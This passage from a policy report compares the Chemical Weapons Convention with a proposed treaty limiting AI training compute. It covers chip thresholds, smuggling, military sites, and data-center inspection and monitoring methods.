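The Convention's tonnage thresholds still work because a tonne of thiodiglycol makes no more mustard gas now than it did in 1997. A computing threshold would be harder to maintain. As chips become faster and cheaper, more hospitals, universities and ordinary companies will exceed 16 H100-equivalents, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods are a reason to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same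 protection, a threshold of 16 would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three, and no government could keep a register of every computer that powerful.

The draft would ban research that makes training more efficient, in order to slow this decline. The Convention has no research ban this broad, since chemists may study almost any reaction for peaceful purposes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also lower the threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either China or the United States could block that approval.

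The other weakness is that owners can stay below the threshold by splitting their chips among sites. A company can avoid declaring thiodiglycol by keeping each of its plants below one tonne, but it then has to run several plants. Chips at different sites, however, can work on the same task over a network. If an owner put 16 H100s at each of 100 sites, no site would exceed the threshold. If all 1,600 chips could train together without losing efficiency, they would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about a week.

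The draft addresses this by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have very fast connections or work together on a task. It also limits the total memory of an undeclared cluster, because large memories would make it easier to train across distant sites. The American export rule also adds up computing across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads. These definitions close the legal loophole, but a link between two sites can be hard to see and easy to switch on after the declaration. Counting all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are, would be safer. In a state-led economy, the treaty would then have to specify whether two state-owned companies count as one owner.

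### Accounting for chips

A catalogue of AI chips would be far shorter than China's catalogue of organic chemicals, because only a few companies design most of the chips. Each entry could give the model number, speed, memory and value in H100-equivalents, so an operator would only have to look up its chips and count them. As with chemicals, borderline cases would be difficult. There is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and an owner can use powerful graphics cards for AI even if the maker sold them for games. The draft therefore counts any hardware that its owner could effectively use for AI. If a chip is not on the open market, a laboratory would need to test the maker's figures.

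Matching sales to declared stocks should work better for chips than matching imports to exports does for chemicals. Chips have serial numbers, and they are not used up in making a product, as thiodiglycol is in making dye. Suppose makers' records show that buyers in one country have received a million chips. Its data centers declare 930,000, dealers hold 20,000 and inspectors have certified the destruction of 10,000, which leaves the government 40,000 to explain. Some or all of these may be in clusters too small to declare, since 40,000 H100s would fill 2,500 clusters of 16. To distinguish such clusters from a hidden data center, the government would need sales records that include small buyers.

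Advance notice of transfers would also prevent most of the bookkeeping mismatches that affect trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, because both sides would record each shipment at the same time.

Smuggling undermines the opening balance. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) mentions an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. The exporter's records may show that these chips went to a third country. China's declared stock could then match its recorded imports while hundreds of thousands of chips were missing from both. The discrepancy would appear in the third country's accounts, so comparing stock with imports works only if transit countries declare their chips too.

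Owners of smuggled chips would also have a reason to hide them, even if they meant to obey every limit on training, because a serial number could lead American investigators to the dealer who broke the export rules. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners or subsidising their electricity if they bring their chips into monitored facilities. A treaty would probably also need an amnesty for chips that owners declare in the first round.

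Domestic production is a more lasting problem. Chips that China makes for itself, like home-produced precursors, leave no foreign sales record. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

As Chinese chips replace imported ones, the declaration will rely more on records from Chinese factories, some of which have state shareholders. If the state controls the chip factory, the data center and the office that compares their figures, matching records are weaker evidence. Inspectors could partly compensate by monitoring the factories, as the draft proposes. They could also estimate past output from the factories' equipment and from purchases of the special memory that AI chips need. These estimates would be rough because outsiders do not know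 how many chips fail during production.

### Who would report in China

State telecom operators such as China Mobile and China Telecom run some of China's large AI data centers, and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent run others. Local governments have built computing centers to attract industry, and the armed forces have their own computers. In the chemical system, most companies file through their city and province. That route would suit a city's computing center, but a cloud company with sites in ten provinces could more easily report directly to Beijing, as China's designated chemical traders do.

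A permit system could probably produce a nearly complete list of large sites. China already licenses companies that sell data center services to the public and reviews the energy use of large construction projects. A company that builds a data center for its own use may not need the license, but it still needs electricity. The state owns the main grid companies, and they know which customers draw several megawatts day and night. A ministry that combined these records could find nearly every ordinary commercial site with more than 10,000 H100s before any operator filled in a form. The capacity hypothesis predicts this advantage, though a market economy could gain much of it by requiring its power companies to report.

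The permits would be much less useful near the draft's threshold. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so they would not stand out in the grid's records. Officials would need to require permits for buying and holding chips rather than for buildings. China's permits for dealers and users of thiodiglycol offer a model, though smuggled chips would escape such permits too. Fines would have to be far higher than the roughly $4,000 a company risks for building an unapproved chemical plant, since even the smallest declarable cluster costs more than 100 times that.

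Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Under the Convention's approach, the country where the equipment is located declares it, so a cluster in Malaysia with a Chinese customer would appear in Malaysia's declaration. That avoids counting chips twice but hides how much computing a Chinese company controls. To show this, declarations would have to name each cluster's largest customers as well as its owner, and cloud companies would regard their customers' names as a commercial secret.

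### Sites with military tenants

The Convention does not exempt military laboratories, and China declares its Schedule 1 work at the Institute of Chemical Defence. An AI treaty could apply the same principle, but military computing is harder to confine to one place. A commercial data center can rent part of its capacity to an army research institute without changing the building. Large American cloud companies also serve the Pentagon, so the United States would face the same difficulty.

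Suppose a state telecom operator runs a campus with 40,000 H100-equivalents and rents 4,000 of them to a military institute. The treaty could handle the site in at least three ways.

| Rule | What the government declares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the military part | 36,000 | The operator can move more chips into the closed hall after the declaration |
| Declare the whole site | 40,000, with no separate figure for military use | Inspectors do not know which areas are sensitive until they arrive |
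| Separate the military part | 36,000 and 4,000, in buildings with their own power and network connections | Rebuilding costs money, and the declaration reveals the size of the military cluster |

The third rule looks best for large sites. An exemption would be dangerous because a government could call an entire training project military. Even the small part of this campus matters, because four thousand H100s could reach the draft's banned level in about three days. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would be easier for new buildings than for existing ones. For sensitive facilities that remain, the draft would allow more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, but those facilities would still have to be on the register.

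Even so, armed forces may resist declaring where their chips are. The draft argues that concentrated chips would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement, so a defence ministry could see the register as a list of targets. Keeping the register confidential, as the OPCW does with its list of chemical plants, would not help much, because the rival government is one of the intended readers.

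### A stronger motive to hide

The chemical industry gave up little when governments renounced chemical weapons. A dye works could go on using thiodiglycol, and its owners had never expected to profit from mustard gas. Limits on AI training would affect a main product of some of the world's largest companies. China and the United States also regard AI as a national priority. Bessent has said American developers must keep their lead, and Trump was reluctant in September to add safeguards that might endanger it. A government that complied would worry about what the other was training in secret, and one hidden project might seem more valuable than a hidden stock of mustard gas.

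The strength of this motive depends on what the treaty restricts. A treaty that only required data centers to be declared would let companies keep training, although it would reveal their capacity to rivals. The draft would stop developers from training larger models, possibly for decades, while letting them run existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept this only if they come to believe that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat, but a later leader might decide that the country's own scientists could build superintelligence safely.

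Supporters of a treaty reply that large data centers are hard to hide. The table gives a judgement of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes, and shows how long each cluster would need to reach the draft's training limit. The power figures are the number of chips multiplied by 700 watts, and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster | Target for registering it |
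|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

The reply is convincing for the largest sites. A data center with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a big building and an electrical substation, and its waste heat shows up on thermal images. Burying the power lines would not do much to hide it, because satellites could see the digging. A government might disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting places such as aluminium smelters. This could mean many visits in China, which makes more than half of the world's aluminium.

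Undeclared sites are easier to identify among large data centers than among chemical plants. A satellite image of a pesticide plant does not show whether it must be declared. An intelligence agency that finds a large data center can check whether it is in the register without the host government's records. Syria was able to omit weapons sites from its declaration for years, but a country would struggle to do the same with a data center campus that uses as much power as a town.

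The reply is much weaker for clusters below about 1,000 chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running for a year could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is 30 times the draft's limit, and the site would draw about a hundredth as much power as the largest one in the table. A government could also run several such sites at once. Whether the resulting model would be dangerous depends on the training methods available by then, and on whether a ban on research had slowed their improvement.

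## Inspecting AI data centers

An inspector at a declared data center could check whether the site exists, how many chips it holds, and what those chips compute. The first two checks would resemble an inspection of a chemical plant, where inspectors compare physical objects with a list. Checking the computations would be a new kind of inspection, because a finished computation may leave nothing behind to examine.

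### Buildings, chips and computations

One visit is enough to establish whether a declared building exists, and for a large site a satellite image may be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that a data center with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. They cite an image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A site would be harder to find than these figures suggest if its owner wanted to hide it, and they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

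Inspectors would count chips by serial number. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 400 of a site's 40,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 chips picked at random from the list would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

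This check cannot find chips that the operator left off the list, so inspectors would also have to walk through the halls and open racks that supposedly hold other equipment. Scher and colleagues propose in their draft agreement that governments avoid mixing AI chips with other computers in declared buildings, which would make the search easier. They concede that this may be more trouble than it is worth, because data centers often mix the two today.

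An operator could also pass the count and then move the chips, or show the same chips at two sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests using security cameras and exit controls between visits. International nuclear inspectors already use numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

Computations are harder to check than chemical production because they leave no residue. Inspectors at Barzah in Syria could detect a chemical that the government had not declared. A chip overwrites its memory with the next task, so one that trained a banned model last week looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. The trained model is a file, which the operator can copy to another building and then delete from the original site. Wasil and colleagues concluded that visiting inspectors could probably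 detect banned training only if the chips kept activity logs, and they warned that an operator could doctor the logs. A treaty would therefore have to set up reliable record-keeping before the computation starts.

### Recording work and running it again

One method, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant but tracks chip time instead of tonnes of chemicals. The operator declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors verify some of those jobs. They then check whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a banned training run.

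Accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 percent of that total. To rule out one such run in a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent.

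Inspectors would need records that the operator cannot alter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare security features inside the chips with devices outside them, such as sensors that measure power use and network taps that intercept data passing between chips. Features inside the chip could reveal the most, but China would have to trust an American company such as Nvidia to build them honestly, and the United States would have to trust China's Huawei. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A simple outside device, made in an older factory, is easier for both sides to examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) includes a schematic design for one, a gateway that would capture all traffic in and out of a cluster for later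 checks.

A company's traffic contains its secrets, so inspectors could not simply take the recordings away. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that would keep them private:

1. While a job runs, a device turns the data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but altered data would no longer match it.
2. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors the code.
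3. For jobs that inspectors want to check, the operator sends the data to a neutral data center that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and test whether the job followed the rules. They can also run part of the job again, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, to see whether it gives the declared result.
5. Both sides learn the verdict, but neither sees the other's data.

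The neutral data center may be the hardest part to create, since it would handle some of the most valuable files of two rival countries. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Reruns also raise technical problems, because the same AI program can give slightly different results on two runs and an operator might craft false data that pass a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list ways to tackle both problems, but expect that operators could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

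A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment. However, developers are learning to train with less communication between chips, and some start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

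If inspectors cannot determine what a site is doing, the draft agreement would require the operator to switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort. It would also be expensive, since 40,000 H100s cost about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices.

### How soon the tools could be ready

Harack and colleagues, the Oxford-led group, thought companies might design, build and install external devices within several months, but that new features inside chips would take several years to spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded each tool's readiness as high, medium or low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 tools on a scale from usable now to speculative.

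| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Count chips during a visit | Possible at once (Scher and Thiergart); high (Barnett and colleagues); usable now (Ansari) |
| Keep inspectors or cameras at a site | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Recognise AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates; untested against deliberate evasion (Ansari) |
| Record traffic with outside devices | Possibly several months of focused work, with open questions about cost and scale (Harack and colleagues) |
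| Meter computations inside new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely (Ansari) |
| Verify rules on data-center computations as a whole | Not today; yes after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

Ansari concluded that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. The sources agree, but they are not fully independent. Ansari takes the timeline for new chips from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which Scher and colleagues also use, and both Aarne and Scher helped write the Oxford report. The Oxford report's five years is an estimate of how long the work would take once governments or companies start paying for it.

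A treaty that limited only the number of chips could start with existing inspection methods, but one that limited training would at first have to rely on permanent inspectors, restricted connections and switched-off chips.

### Visiting every large site

Suppose a country declares 200 data centers with two million H100-equivalents in total. Forty large sites hold 40,000 each, and 160 small ones hold 2,500 each. The table compares a limit of 20 visits a year, like the Convention's, with a rule that inspectors visit every large site and a tenth of the small ones each year.

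| | 20 visits at random | 20 visits, all to large sites | Every large site, plus 16 small ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 20 | 20 | 56 |
| Yearly chance of a visit, large site | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Yearly chance of a visit, small site | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Share of the country's chips at visited sites | 10% on average | 40% | 82% |

Under the random rule, a large site would have a 35 percent chance of going ten years without a visit. The Convention's full formula would allow even fewer visits: three plus 5 percent of 200 sites, or 13 a year. The yearly rule would not need a large staff. If each visit took 18 inspector-days, the average for a Schedule 2 inspection in 2024, 56 visits would take about 1,000 inspector-days, or five inspectors each spending 200 days a year on site.

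Yearly visits are well suited to counting chips, because moving 40,000 of them is a big job that cameras would record. But a large site in this example could complete a banned training run in seven hours, and a small one in under five days, so yearly visits are a poor way to check computations. Recording devices would have to monitor both kinds of site between visits.

Several of the Convention's rules would therefore work badly in an AI treaty:

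| Convention rule | Problem at a data center | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 visits a year to most kinds of plant in one country | The chance of a visit falls as the industry grows | Yearly visits to every large site |
| Five days' notice at most plants | An operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes | Short notice, with devices that record all year |
| Access to records by agreement at most plants | Records may be the only evidence of a computation | A right to the records at every site |
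| Sampling that is optional at most plants | Inspectors could not test the operator's account of a job | A right to choose jobs for a rerun |
| Broad bands for total output | A band could hide thousands of chips | Exact counts with serial numbers |
| Key numbers fixed in the treaty | Chips and training methods change quickly | A technical body that can revise the numbers |

Other Chemical Weapons Convention rules are worth copying for AI data centers. Routine visits imply no accusation, which makes them easier to accept, and a government cannot remove an inspector from a team after receiving notice of a visit.

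### Secrets in the same building

A data center can hold more kinds of secrets than a pesticide plant. A developer may store the weights of its newest model (the numbers that training produces) in one hall, and anyone who copies them has the model. A cloud company may run its customers' software in the next hall, and a ministry may rent a third.

Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a plant cover a machine or log off a computer, would work for counting chips. Staff could blank the screens and let inspectors pick racks at random, because inspectors cannot learn anything about the files from a serial number. In the ministry's hall, inspectors might have to rely on meters on the power supply and the network cable, which would give only an estimate of the number of chips.

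The same techniques fail for computations, because the host would be covering what inspectors need to check. The developer and the cloud company could send data to the neutral facility, but a ministry would probably refuse to send intelligence files to a building that a rival helps to guard. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitoring devices before the army moved them to a secret location. The ministry would still have to trust the devices.

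Scher and colleagues warn that other members might find the draft's lighter inspections of sensitive sites unfair. A cap on the number of chips at these sites would at least stop a government from calling most of its chips sensitive.

### Why states resist being watched

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control because it must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data center might likewise have reasons other than hiding a violation.

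*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on two features from that work: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may be in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between these cases because they are large and visible, but one cluster can serve research, commercial customers and the military.

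Chemical plants are also in between, and governments still agreed to inspect them. But they asked most plants for very little information, so that few secrets would be at risk. An AI treaty that limited training would need far more detail from each site.

Daley thinks better monitoring could even make agreement harder. A long series of innocent-looking reports might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. A government that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less certain that it was complying, and would demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. A dispute over whether to allow 20 or 56 visits to data centers could likewise end in a narrower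 agreement.

The neutral facility is meant to break this cycle by releasing a verdict without the data behind it. Daley considers it unproven that any such filter would hold against a hostile state. A government that expected a lasting advantage from being first might reject even monitoring that worked perfectly, because it would want to keep its progress secret.

Inspections would probably burden closed societies more than open ones. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does not harm a country's security if foreign intelligence already knows everything the inspection would reveal. In an open society, building permits, company reports and journalists already disclose much about large data centers, so a chip count would add little. A more secretive government would reveal more, and might have to show that it had fewer chips than its rivals believed.

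Checks on computations would put more of the burden on the country with the best models, since it has the most to lose from a leak. That country is currently the United States, where companies could also go to court to protect trade secrets. China could order a state-owned operator to install the devices.

A treaty that relied heavily on whistleblowers would give China more assurance about the United States than it gave the United States about China, as the conflict hypothesis would predict. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the quickest methods to set up, but their value depends on whether employees dare to talk. An American engineer who knew of a secret training run could go to a journalist or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by reporting one, especially if the state owned the data center.

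### What past treaties suggest

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days using it to look for lessons about AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and reported three patterns:

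- Treaties between two states relied on the states' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for two-state treaties.
- All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference were in two-state treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.
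- International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras that run all the time, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled partly on the OPCW. If the treaty began with only China and the United States, however, the same figures would favor having the two countries inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither group was allowed into the factories. A similar arrangement for a data center would put a resident inspector at the gate and a sealed device on the network cable.

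*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, START I, scored 59, while the ban on biological weapons scored 19. Political conditions explained the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did, and agreements among many states tended to score lower. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had several parties and still scored 49, but only Iran had to accept its inspections.

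These scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure treaty rules rather than how well the rules worked. The scores still support starting with reports and triggers for AI. Wan and colleagues expect governments to resist deep access to AI systems and training data.

### Staff, speed and automatic alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a government's request. An unexplained change in computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. Governments' reluctance to accuse each other has left the Convention's own challenge inspections unused.

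Recruiting and keeping skilled AI inspectors could be difficult. OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because its staff can generally stay only seven years, a rule that an AI treaty should not copy. Most AI inspectors would count chips and check seals, which doesn't require a top engineer's skills. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about half the OPCW's budget but only 4 percent of the price of 40,000 H100s.

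The speed of change is a harder problem. The Convention's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The draft agreement would let its technical body update the inspection methods, but each update could reopen the argument about espionage, because a new method may reveal something the old one did not.

An automatic alarm might be based on power use. A site that declares 40,000 H100s should use about 28 megawatts for its chips. If meters showed 40 megawatts for a week, the inspectorate would send a team. No government would have to accuse another, reveal a spy or risk its reputation on the result.

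False alarms could overwhelm such a system. Checking 200 sites weekly would mean 10,400 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would cause 104 needless inspections a year in one country. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Another problem is that China's main grid companies belong to the state, so their figures would come from the government under inspection. Sealed meters owned by the inspectorate would be more trustworthy, but they would cover only declared sites.

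Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a rule under which an alarm triggers an inspection it cannot stop. American law lets the president refuse a chemical inspection on security grounds, and China still cites the mistaken search of the *Yinhe*. A compromise could borrow the Convention's "red light" rule. The host would have a day to explain the alarm, and the inspection would then go ahead unless the treaty's council voted to stop it. If the council had only two members, both would have to agree to stop it.

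Even a fast inspection could come too late. Daley argues that detecting a banned training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning, and a site with 40,000 H100s needs only seven hours for such a run. An alarm that remotely shut down the chips could stop the run in time, but Ansari expects many states to reject this because whoever controlled the switch would have power over their economies. Governments might more readily accept an alarm that preserved evidence by locking the site's records until inspectors arrived, though it would not stop the run.
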